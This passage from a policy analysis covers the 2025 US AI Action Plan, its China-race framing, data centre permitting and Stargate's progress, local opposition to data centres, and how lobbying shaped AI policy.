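| Controls on the H20 chip | Anthropic | Not included |
| Promotion of American AI abroad | OpenAI, Google | Included |
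| Support for open models | CDT, CSET | Included |
| Independent oversight of national security AI | CDT | Not included |
| Whistleblower protection at AI companies | CSET | Not included |

These matches do not prove that the companies influenced the plan. Vance had announced his four priorities a month before the comment deadline, and all four reappeared in the plan, so the companies may have asked for what they already expected to get. Lehane began OpenAI's submission by quoting Trump's order. The documents also do little to show where the plan's ideas came from, because commenters had to let the government reuse the contents of their submissions "without attribution".

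Some commenters did claim credit. On the day of the release, Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. The wholesalers' trade association, one of dozens of supporters listed in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), made the same claim about its own submission. But the plan covers so much that almost any large organisation could find something it had asked for.

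There is better evidence that the industry had good access to officials. Lehane called the administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, citing the nonprofit Issue One, reported that eight of the largest technology companies spent a combined $36 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025. According to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, the Hill and Valley Forum and the All-In podcast hosted the launch event. Jacob Helberg, who had worked on the Commission's AGI proposal, co-founded the forum, and David Sacks, one of the officials in charge of the plan, co-hosts the podcast.

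Still, the companies did not get everything. The plan left out copyright, although Trump took their side on the issue in his speech at the launch. It also left out the export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip that Anthropic wanted, and the administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell the chip to China again.

### The three pillars and the meaning of "dominance"

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. The first, innovation, covers deregulation, open models, scientific data, AI in government, and research on how AI systems work and how to test them. The second, infrastructure, mainly covers data centres, power, chip factories and the workers to build them, with some measures on cybersecurity. Under the third, which concerns other countries, officials wanted to sell American AI to allies, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and test frontier models for dangers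 such as help with biological weapons.

"Dominance" could mean at least four things here. The first is having the best models, and the White House wanted "the most powerful AI systems in the world". The second is market share abroad. The plan calls for exporting American hardware, models and applications to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", and in a launch statement from the White House (2025), Marco Rubio hoped the world would continue "to run on American technology". The third is military superiority, and the fourth is the power to set the technical standards that other countries follow.

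The plan comes closest to defining dominance in its introduction, which predicts that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In this account, market share leads to the other advantages. This is close to what Lehane called "winning diffusion", which means getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI.

This race differs from the Commission's. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and it does not argue that a small lead could become permanent because AI will improve itself. That argument is the best reason to worry about a delay of a few months. If winning means having the most customers, a country that falls slightly behind can still catch up, as companies often do. A large user base can be hard to dislodge, especially once users have built their own software around a product, but that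 is a reason to sell reliable products abroad and hardly a reason to skip safety tests to release a model a few weeks earlier.

The different kinds of dominance can also conflict. Selling chips widely increases market share, but it may help other countries build models that rival American ones. Officials wanted American open models to become global standards, but Chinese companies can also download and learn from them. The plan gives no rule for resolving these conflicts. It also sets no measure of success, such as a target share of the world market or a minimum lead over Chinese models. Officials could therefore cite dominance as a reason either to restrict a technology or to export it.

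### Sorting the actions

Officials said the plan contained more than 90 policy actions. It lists 103 bullet points under its recommendations, but one, on building national security evaluations, appears twice, so 102 are distinct.

Most of the plan's actions fit into one of three groups. The grouping depends on what an action would do first if officials carried it out as worded, not on the heading it appears under. Speed covers actions that remove or loosen a rule, or add resources such as data, power, research money or construction workers. Protection covers actions that guard against the failure, misuse or theft of AI, or keep the technology from adversaries. Sales and adoption covers actions that get more people, agencies or countries to use AI.

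| Pillar | Speed | Protection | Sales or adoption | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 22 | 12 | 18 | 6 | 58 |
| Infrastructure | 17 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 29 |
| Diplomacy and security | 0 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Total | 39 | 36 | 20 | 7 | 102 |

Of the other seven actions, four deal with studying job losses and retraining workers, two with countering ideological bias, and one with international negotiations over AI rules.

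Classifying the plan's actions takes judgement. In the section on evaluations, for example, the White House proposed investing in testbeds where researchers could try AI systems under realistic conditions. This action counts as adoption, although testing sounds protective, because its stated purpose is to help researchers "prototype new AI systems and translate them to the market".

The research programme on interpretability and AI control is harder to classify. Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a particular output. The White House justified the programme partly on military grounds, since the armed forces cannot safely rely on systems whose behaviour they cannot predict. The armed forces would probably use AI more if the research succeeded. The programme counts as protection because it would first make AI systems easier to understand and control. A reader who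 gave more weight to the military purpose could count all three interpretability actions as adoption, leaving 33 protective actions and 23 on sales or adoption.

Protection is a broad category too. Of its 36 actions, 13 concern security, intelligence on foreign projects or incident response, 11 concern testing or understanding models, and seven concern export controls. Three more concern fake evidence in court, and the last two concern the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

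### Where China appears in the plan

The word "China" appears twice in the plan, which explains the count Dodge and Hochberg complained about. The first mention is in the introduction to the infrastructure pillar, where the White House contrasted America's stagnant energy capacity with China's rapid construction. The second is in an instruction for the government's AI testing centre to check models from the People's Republic of China for censorship and Communist Party talking points, the only action in the plan that names the country. The adjective "Chinese" appears a few more times, including in a heading about countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

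Six other actions mention "adversaries" and one mentions "countries of concern", terms that clearly include China. Six of these seven are protective, such as tighter chip controls and tests of foreign AI for backdoors. The other is to compare how fast American and rival security agencies are adopting AI.

None of the plan's 39 actions to accelerate AI mentions China or an adversary. The plan connects them to the race only in its title, its introduction and the text between the lists of actions. That connection is reasonable for power plants, since the White House had just described China's lead in building them. But the White House never explained how several of the other actions, such as a review of old consumer protection cases, would help America stay ahead of China.

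Just before the launch, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reported a prediction by its co-director, Amba Kak, that whenever people asked about their jobs, their children or the environment, they would be told "But what about China?" The reactions to the plan support her prediction more than the plan itself does. In the White House's collection of praise, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited "a fierce competition with China" while welcoming a better regulatory environment for companies like his. The mining association said America's coal plants were essential to US leadership in AI.

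### The orders on exports and "woke AI"

Trump signed three executive orders with the plan, on data centre permits, exports and ideological bias, according to Marshall Gerstein's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Under the export order, the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" packages. A foreign health ministry, for example, might buy American chips, cloud services, a language model and hospital software together, with help from American government loans. It would then find it hard to switch to a Chinese supplier. The order therefore promotes dominance in market share, and it could make American products more attractive in countries where Chinese companies offer cheap equipment and free models. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the government planned at the same time to tighten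 restrictions on transfers to "countries of concern".

The order on "woke AI" requires the language models that federal agencies buy to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers can still sell other models to the public, but they may not want to maintain a separate version for the government. The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of bias, which makes its promise of neutrality harder to believe.

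This order does little to speed up AI development. It gives American developers another requirement to meet and gives contract officers the difficult job of judging whether a model is neutral. The plan itself sets only one condition specifically for frontier developers, the same requirement to keep ideological bias out of the models they sell to the government.

### What officials had carried out by late 2026

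Some of the work began quickly. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, opened a website where agencies could try models from several companies. In September OSTP followed the plan's first recommendation by asking which federal rules were holding AI back, an early step towards changing them. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) set a deadline of 27 October for replies.

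The testing centre carried out the plan's one action that names China when it evaluated DeepSeek in September. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives more often than American models did. The export programme moved more slowly. In October, the government was still seeking comments on it through a notice in the Federal Register (2025), with a deadline in late November.

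In December the White House budget office issued guidance on the two principles for unbiased AI and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The same month, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the plan's call to review old cases. Trump's order against state AI laws also went further than the plan's mild advice on federal funding by specifically threatening states' broadband money.

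Officials had been more careful about the states in July, when they wrote that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". But EPIC immediately objected in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that the funding clause revived part of the moratorium senators had just rejected.

The protective work depended heavily on the testing centre. The centre's further agreements with frontier developers in May 2026 were real progress on the national security evaluations recommended in the plan. But under the plan, the centre is also supposed to share good practice with other agencies and the research community, which became difficult once it stopped publishing its research.

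### Deregulation or safety?

Early news coverage mostly treated the plan as deregulation. Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) described it as a bid for dominance through "sweeping deregulation". Critics also saw it as deregulation and thought it would harm the public. More than 90 groups had launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, presented as an answer to an industry-backed agenda. One reaction in Tech Policy Press called the plan "highly unbalanced" because it promoted AI while largely failing to address its possible harms to people.

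Other readers noticed the plan's safety provisions. The neutral summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists interpretability, evaluations and biosecurity among the priorities. Anthropic called the plan's emphasis on misuse and future risks "appropriate and excellent" but still wanted developers to report publicly on their safety tests.

The counts support the second group. There are nearly as many protective actions as actions for speed, and only about ten of the 39 speed actions mainly remove or loosen rules. The others add data, research, electricity or trained workers. Most of this would be better described as industrial policy than as deregulation.

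However, this count gives every action equal weight, even though easing environmental rules for a whole industry could matter far more than holding two meetings a year on AI evaluations. Many of the protective actions consist of convening, supporting, sharing or publishing something, and the plan provides no money for them. The low number of deregulatory actions is also a little misleading, because Trump had already revoked the 2023 order and few federal rules on AI were left to remove.

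The plan's biggest weakness is that it puts no safety duties on frontier developers, who do not have to test their models, report the results or delay a release if the results are bad. The government would get better at finding dangers, but it would see a model before release only if the developer agreed. Most companies might well cooperate, as several already had, but a company that is behind in the race and has cut its own testing to catch up has the most reason to refuse.

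It is therefore accurate to call the plan deregulatory in what it requires of AI companies, but that description understates the work planned inside government. Biosecurity is the main exception to the voluntary approach. Institutions that receive federal research money would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and officials wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

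## Data centres and power plants as a contest with China

The White House's Action Plan compared America's electricity supply with China's. Electricity supply is a real problem for AI developers, who can get more chips within months if manufacturers have them to sell but must wait years for a transmission line or a large power plant. Biden and Trump both tried to shorten the wait in 2025, and both cited national security.

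### Why electricity became the main physical limit

A large data centre used to draw a few tens of megawatts. Stargate, the venture led by OpenAI and SoftBank, has seven American sites that would together draw more than 9 gigawatts, close to New York City's peak demand, according to *OpenAI Stargate*, an April 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI. American electricity use had barely grown for about fifteen years before the AI boom, so utilities had little experience serving a customer that wanted as much power as a city.

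A developer needs a big site, preferably near high-voltage lines or a gas pipeline, and then several approvals. Some of these steps can run in parallel.

| Step | Who decides | How long it can take |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | City or county | Months, or longer if residents object |
| Connection to the grid | Utility or regional grid operator | Up to seven years for the largest data centres in northern Virginia in 2024 |
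| New power plant for the grid | Grid operator and state | Nearly five years from application to operation for a typical project finished in 2023 |
| Air permit for gas turbines | Usually the state | Up to a year after a complete application, for a major polluter |
| Full environmental review | Federal agencies, only if they have a decision to make | Two years under limits that Congress set in 2023, with extensions |
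| Construction | Developer | About 16 months for the first Stargate building |

Connecting to the grid is often the slowest step. A utility has to work out whether its lines and power plants could serve the new customer on the hottest day of the year, and it may then have to build a substation or strengthen the lines. Developers also apply in several places and build in only one, so the queue includes many projects that will never be built.

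At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Epoch AI expects this to save time but raise costs. Developers that choose gas still need an air permit and turbines, and by 2025 manufacturers had sold much of their turbine production years ahead.

Federal environmental review applies to fewer projects than the political debate might suggest. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own major decisions, such as leasing land or issuing certain permits. A data centre on private land that needs no such decision is not subject to NEPA review.

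### The two infrastructure orders

Biden's order of 14 January 2025 also aimed to build quickly. He wanted companies to begin construction on federal land by the start of 2026 and reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Trump replaced it on 23 July with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an order published in the Federal Register.

| | Biden's order | Trump's order |
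|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Winners of a competition to build frontier AI data centres on federal sites | Any AI data centre that adds more than 100 megawatts of demand; many large power, grid and chip projects that supply data centres |
| Land | At least three sites each from the Defense and Energy departments, if possible | Sites from the Interior, Energy and Defense departments; help with reusing polluted industrial land |
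| Power | New clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour | No clean-power condition |
| Costs | Developer pays for power, transmission, reviews and the land's market rent | Possible federal loans, grants, tax incentives and purchase agreements |
| AI security and safety | Standards for protecting model weights; agreement with the AI Safety Institute on evaluating models | No such conditions |
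| Environmental review | One broad study of data centres, then site reviews that build on it | New exemptions and faster procedures |

Biden's condition on clean power was demanding because a company could not count extra solar power bought at noon against electricity it used at midnight. It would have needed batteries, nuclear or geothermal power, or something similar. Biden also wanted developers to use, or plan to use, some American-made chips and to offer spare computing power to small firms. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), he promised that the programme would not "impose any new costs on American families".

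These conditions applied only to federal sites. Companies could build on private land instead, and most did, so revoking the order freed few developers from its requirements. No company had won a federal site by 30 June 2025, the order's deadline for choosing winners.

Trump's order mainly narrows the cases in which NEPA requires a detailed study. Agencies can create "categorical exclusions" for types of action that normally have no significant environmental effect, and Trump told them to do so for data centres and their suppliers. The order also treats federal funding of less than half a project's cost as too small to give the government substantial control. Agencies would therefore presume that $900 million in federal loans for a $2 billion data centre did not trigger a review.

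The order also shortens reviews under other laws. Wildlife officials would assess common construction work once for a ten-year period, and the Army would consider a general permit for data centres that affect rivers or wetlands. The government could also put projects on a public dashboard with a timetable for each approval. But the laws themselves remain in force, and a court could still reject an exemption that an agency had not justified.

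Both presidents invoked national security, but their orders set different requirements for developers. Biden's order, as published in the Federal Register, lists keeping powerful future systems away from adversaries among the reasons for building at home, and the lease terms follow from that concern. Developers would have had to protect their model weights and limit the role of investors whom officials considered a risk. Trump's order mentions neither China nor adversaries. A project can qualify by protecting national security, among other ways, but the operator does not have to protect its models from theft, which is a strange omission if the purpose is to stay ahead of China.

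### The Stargate announcement

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump stood beside three executives at the White House as they announced Stargate. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* described a new venture that "intends to invest" $500 billion in AI infrastructure over four years, beginning with $100 billion immediately. The data centres would serve OpenAI. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations.

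The $500 billion was a target, and the partners did not have all of the first $100 billion. They expected to borrow part of it from outside lenders, with SoftBank raising the debt, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

The speakers said fairly little about China. Trump said, "China is a competitor, and others are competitors," when explaining why he wanted the technology in America (The American Presidency Project). The executives talked about more distant goals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke of AGI getting "built here" (Defense One, 2025). Masayoshi Son of SoftBank said AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was not the goal, because superintelligence would follow (Fortune, 2025). In its written announcement, OpenAI promised American leadership and a "strategic capability" for national security. But two of the four initial shareholders were foreign,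 so "American" leadership referred to where the computers would be and who would use them.

Defense One noted that Trump took credit for organising the project but did not explain what the government would contribute. He did promise to help "a lot through emergency declarations" and to let the companies generate power at their own sites. He had declared a national energy emergency the previous day.

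Crews started clearing land for the first site, in Abilene, Texas, around the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which tracks the campus through satellite images, company statements and official filings. Biden was still president then, and neither infrastructure order had been issued.

### What the companies had built by late 2026

The group that built the Abilene site differed somewhat from the venture presented at the White House. While construction was under way, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* cited reports that the joint company had yet to sign any contracts, and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. Lancium found the land and arranged the power, for which it raised $600 million, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe,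 a former cryptocurrency miner, put up the buildings, and Oracle owns the chips.

In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five more data centre sites. Their plans then totalled 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). The table gives each site's total capacity, including cooling, and its latest recorded progress.

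| Site | Planned capacity | Power | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Grid and on-site gas | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | On-site gas | Nothing online in July 2026 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new plants and storage for the site | Nothing online in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Foundation work in April 2026 |
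| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and batteries | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Local utility, with batteries | Foundation work in April 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably the grid | Some land cleared by April 2026 |

The first Abilene building was fully working by late September 2025, about 16 months after crews began clearing the land. One reason for the speed was that the developers chose a site with a 200-megawatt substation, dating from 2022, that could power the first two buildings. This let them largely avoid the longest wait in the process.

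Crusoe had planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI, however, had estimated that they started up in late May. Problems with power and cooling equipment also took the campus offline for days at a time during its first winter. In September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts for computing. Epoch AI thinks the last two were probably running by 1 November, which would bring the total to 824 megawatts.

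By the same estimate, the finished campus cost $31.2 billion. That is about 6% of $500 billion and less than a third of the sum the partners had promised to start spending immediately, although it excludes money already spent at the other six sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects a cost of $53 billion for the second Texas site, and its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* projects $32.5 billion for the third. Together, the three completed Texas sites would cost less than a quarter of the $500 billion.

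OpenAI also gave up a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts and decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. This set back Stargate but hardly American AI, since another American company wanted the power.

Stargate was far from complete, but the companies had built one of the world's largest AI data centres in under two and a half years and had started enough others to make a much larger total plausible by 2029.

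### What the federal government supplied

Stargate's announced funding was entirely private. Trump's July order asked the Commerce Department to set up a programme of financial support, but the programme could use only money that Congress had already provided. Federal financial help has mostly been less direct. Under the tax law that Trump signed in July 2025, companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year instead of over several years. This is valuable to profitable companies that buy billions of dollars' worth of servers, though it applies to other industries too. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent $1 billion for the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose owner will sell the power to Microsoft.

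OpenAI's finance chief suggested that month that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure, but David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, and the company withdrew the idea.

Faster federal permits did little for Abilene, at least at first. The July order came more than a year after work began there and about two months before the first building was fully operational. The filings Epoch AI used to reconstruct the site's progress include an application for an air permit and a Texas building registration. Like Abilene, other data centres on private land depend mainly on local zoning boards, state regulators and utilities, which the order could not overrule.

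The order may do more for later projects that need a federal permit. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers explicitly included data centres in its general permit for commercial buildings, so a developer does not need an individual permit if the project destroys no more than half an acre of wetland. A campus of a thousand acres could easily exceed that limit. The order also did little about the wait for a grid connection. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, took up that problem in October 2025 by asking the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to consider standard rules for connecting very large customers.

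The faster reviews could matter more on federal land, because leasing it is a federal decision. The Energy Department listed 16 possible sites in April 2025, while Biden's order was still in force. In July it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force offered land on five bases in October. These steps made progress on one of Biden's main ideas, but without his conditions. None of the seven Stargate sites is among these locations.

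Political backing is the easiest federal contribution to document. Trump hosted Stargate's launch at the White House and kept defending data centres after they became unpopular. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reported that by August 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, he was putting his own political standing behind them. Investors were also campaigning for data centres. One of them, Gavin Baker, argued that they pay large property taxes, create work for electricians and plumbers, and can recycle most of their cooling water.

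Presidential support can also provoke resistance. In a news report carried by LexisNexis, Craig High, a Trump supporter in Pennsylvania, told Washington to "stay out" and blamed both parties for giving developers regulatory relief.

### Local opposition and the claims about China

In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). Novara Media's *Trump Lashes Out at Data Centre Opponents* cited figures from the research group Data Center Watch showing that developers cancelled 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. Lordstown, a Stargate site, banned future data centres.

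The opposition crosses party lines. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, on the left, called for a national moratorium, while the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, paused new projects. In Wisconsin, a Republican candidate for governor ran a television advertisement against "Data Center David Crowley", a Democrat who had praised the industry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In NPR's *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution called the opposition "a real grassroots movement". He thought it also drew on wider fears about AI, including job losses.

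Some investors and officials suspected China of being behind some of the opposition to data centres. In May the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for part of it. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who was backing a giant data centre in Utah called Stratos, claimed to have found two "cells" working for the Chinese government. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR report, examined his accusations. One supposed cell was a Democratic consultancy that had posted about the project on social media. The other, Alliance for a Better Utah, had annual revenue of about $200,000, in line with the previous decade. That is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's talk of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. Both groups denied the claim.

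There was some evidence of Chinese interference. In June, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts, probably run by a Chinese company for provincial governments, that had used ChatGPT to write posts against data centres. The operators posed as Americans and complained about electricity prices. But Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of such campaigns, said "the debate existed already" and saw no sign that the posts had influenced it. OpenAI needs data centres and had reason to exaggerate foreign involvement, so its conclusion carries some weight. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, had not found much either, though he could not rule out secret payments. He said Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres.

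Trump changed his position over the summer. On 4 June he rejected the claim that China was behind the opposition to data centres, even as Republican leaders in the House were making it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US* (2026). By 5 August he was making the claim himself, according to a South China Morning Post headline cited by Observatorio Global UDLAP. His best-known post, on 31 August, was more careful. He wrote that China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", as quoted in ABC News' *Let Data Reign* (2026), which could be true even if China had not caused the protests.

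The next day, residents near an AI facility in Virginia said they objected to noise, fumes and gas turbines, according to a South China Morning Post report carried by The Star, *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (2026). Vice President Vance had also offered a domestic explanation, attributing "probably 99%" of the backlash to higher electricity bills. He proposed that developers build their own power plants. That might protect other customers from some of the costs, but the Virginia residents were already objecting to a gas plant beside the data centre.

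Trump had gone further in an interview that aired on 23 August, saying that data centres were not taking power from the grid and that America led China "by a lot" (Axios' *Trump says communities that oppose data centers are "making a mistake"* (2026)). Stargate alone is enough to disprove the claim about the grid, since its Abilene site uses grid power and its Michigan site will get all its electricity from the local utility. If America's lead is as large as he said, a town that takes another year to negotiate over noise or water threatens it less.

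A town's refusal helps China only if the company cannot build elsewhere in America. Trump himself said, when criticising the pause in Texas, that "there are other communities that want it". If enough places refuse, developers could run short of sites with power, and some might build abroad. But that would be the combined effect of many local decisions, and calling each one a gift to China does not address residents' concerns about the turbines next door.

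## Whether race framing caused the shift or only justified it

Trump backed data centres throughout 2026, before and after he began blaming China for the opposition to them, so the policy probably never depended on that belief. Similar before-and-after comparisons help show whether race framing caused the larger decisions.

### What would count as a cause

Race framing caused a decision if officials would have decided otherwise without it, or would have acted much later or less forcefully. It only justified the decision if they would have done the same thing and given another reason. Nobody can rerun 2025 without a Chinese rival, but some facts fit one account better than the other:

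- If officials promised a decision before they began citing China, they probably had other reasons for it.
- If two administrations both feared losing to China but regulated AI differently, the fear does not account for the difference.
- If officials act on the fear even when it costs their allies money, it is probably sincere.
- If the argument stays the same while the decision changes, something else changed the decision.

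These tests fail when either of two motives would have been enough on its own. Suppose Trump would have repealed the 2023 order out of dislike for regulation alone, and also out of fear of China alone. Taking away either motive would not have prevented the repeal, so neither would count as the cause, although both were real.

The argument could also work on people other than the president. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, an official who wants a policy for other reasons may still need to invoke China to win votes or silence objections. Race framing would then help cause the policy even though it was not the official's motive.

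### Who carried the argument to Washington

The fullest history is by Liu, a journalist writing for Transformer. Much of it is based on a 2026 paper Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu compares what companies, investors and officials said about China with what they wanted from the government at the time.

The account begins in 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the warning was just a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would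 let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Military suppliers cited the race with China to ask for bigger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. The Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt chaired, officially backed the argument in 2021. It recommended five times as much Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Liu, citing Wired, traces the Biden administration's chip controls of October 2022 to a few people who had overlapped at Georgetown's CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission. After ChatGPT came out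 that November, some senior officials began to worry that AGI would arrive soon and give its first owner lasting dominance.

By 2024 investors were citing competition with China as a reason to oppose domestic AI safety rules. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to make companies test their most powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his veto message he mainly objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their use was.

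The day after Trump's second inauguration, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling him that America "Must Win the AI War". Later that year, Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million. It promised to oppose policies that would help China gain the upper hand in AI.

The people making this argument wanted different things. Schmidt, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and researchers at CSET and RAND wanted to keep advanced chips from China. David Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz and Meta wanted fewer rules at home, and Nvidia wanted to sell chips abroad. The first group had more influence under Biden and the second under Trump, which would explain why policy could change so much while the talk about China continued.

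Liu's history is good evidence of who used the argument and what they stood to gain, but weaker evidence that it worked. Liu does not compare requests that mentioned China with similar ones that didn't, so it is hard to tell how much mentioning China helped. Liu also accepts that some promoters sincerely believed the argument. Liu discloses a possible conflict of interest, since Transformer's main funder also funded CSET and RAND. Liu names both among the groups that shaped Biden's policy, so the funding does not seem to have protected them.

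*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, puts more weight on government. Its review of academic and policy writing finds that the narrative came largely from officials and policy commentators who saw AI's military uses as vital to national security, although critics also blame commercial interests. The chronology gives this view some support. The first Trump administration called China's economic rise a military threat in its 2017 National Security Strategy, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), so Zuckerberg was appealing to a fear that officials already had.

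### What senators heard

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony by theme and found three recurring beliefs: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and American companies were building it in the nation's interest. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

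Rijul Gupta, who runs the AI company DeepMedia, warned senators against "the Chinese model approach", meaning state-driven rules. William Dally of Nvidia wanted the senators to weigh national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and wanted America to promote AI that strengthened democracy and open markets. Leach argues that such language made stricter regulation look foreign, even anti-American.

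The study shows that senators of the governing party repeated the industry's themes, but it doesn't measure how often anyone mentioned China or whether the testimony changed anyone's mind. Leach also gives inconsistent figures for the industry's share of the witnesses. In the text, Leach counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, with eight classed as tech industry and five more as partly or formerly in the industry.

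Some participants' proposals also count against a strong effect. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Altman asked for a new agency to license the most powerful models. That September Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, proposed both a licensing system and export controls to keep advanced AI from China. They evidently saw no contradiction between competing with China and making American developers get a licence.

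The tone had changed two years later, when the Senate Commerce Committee held the "Winning the AI Race" hearing that Ted Cruz had announced, on 8 May 2025. Abiri quotes Cruz as saying "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, as saying "we want to win against China". Altman now asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", and said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead.

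Concern about China does not easily explain why Altman changed his mind about licences, since he had been warning about a Chinese AGI project since 2017. By 2025, OpenAI had more to lose and a president who disliked regulation had taken office. Senators Cruz and Cantwell are an even better comparison. They agreed on the need to beat China, but weeks later Cruz was promoting a moratorium on state AI laws and Cantwell was helping to defeat it.

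### Biden's officials made the same argument

In January 2025 Axios reporters described private conversations with Biden's senior officials. The officials worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but the reporters wrote, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that the officials had planned all their decisions to stop China from "beating us to the AI punch". Biden said something similar in his farewell address on 15 January. Abiri notes that he insisted that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and warned that without safeguards the technology could create new threats.

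The Biden administration also described AI as a race with China, yet it kept its reporting requirements for developers and its safety institute until it left office. Race framing was therefore not enough to produce deregulation. It could even be a reason for oversight, because officials who want to protect a lead need to know whether companies are guarding their model weights.

There are two reasons for caution. Officials who are about to leave office like to look tough on a rival, so they may have exaggerated how much China had guided them. Fear of China may also have weakened Biden's rules. He required reports on large models but never asked Congress to make developers get a licence, as he might have done without a Chinese competitor. Nothing in his order shows that he held back for this reason.

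### DeepSeek and the timing of the repeal

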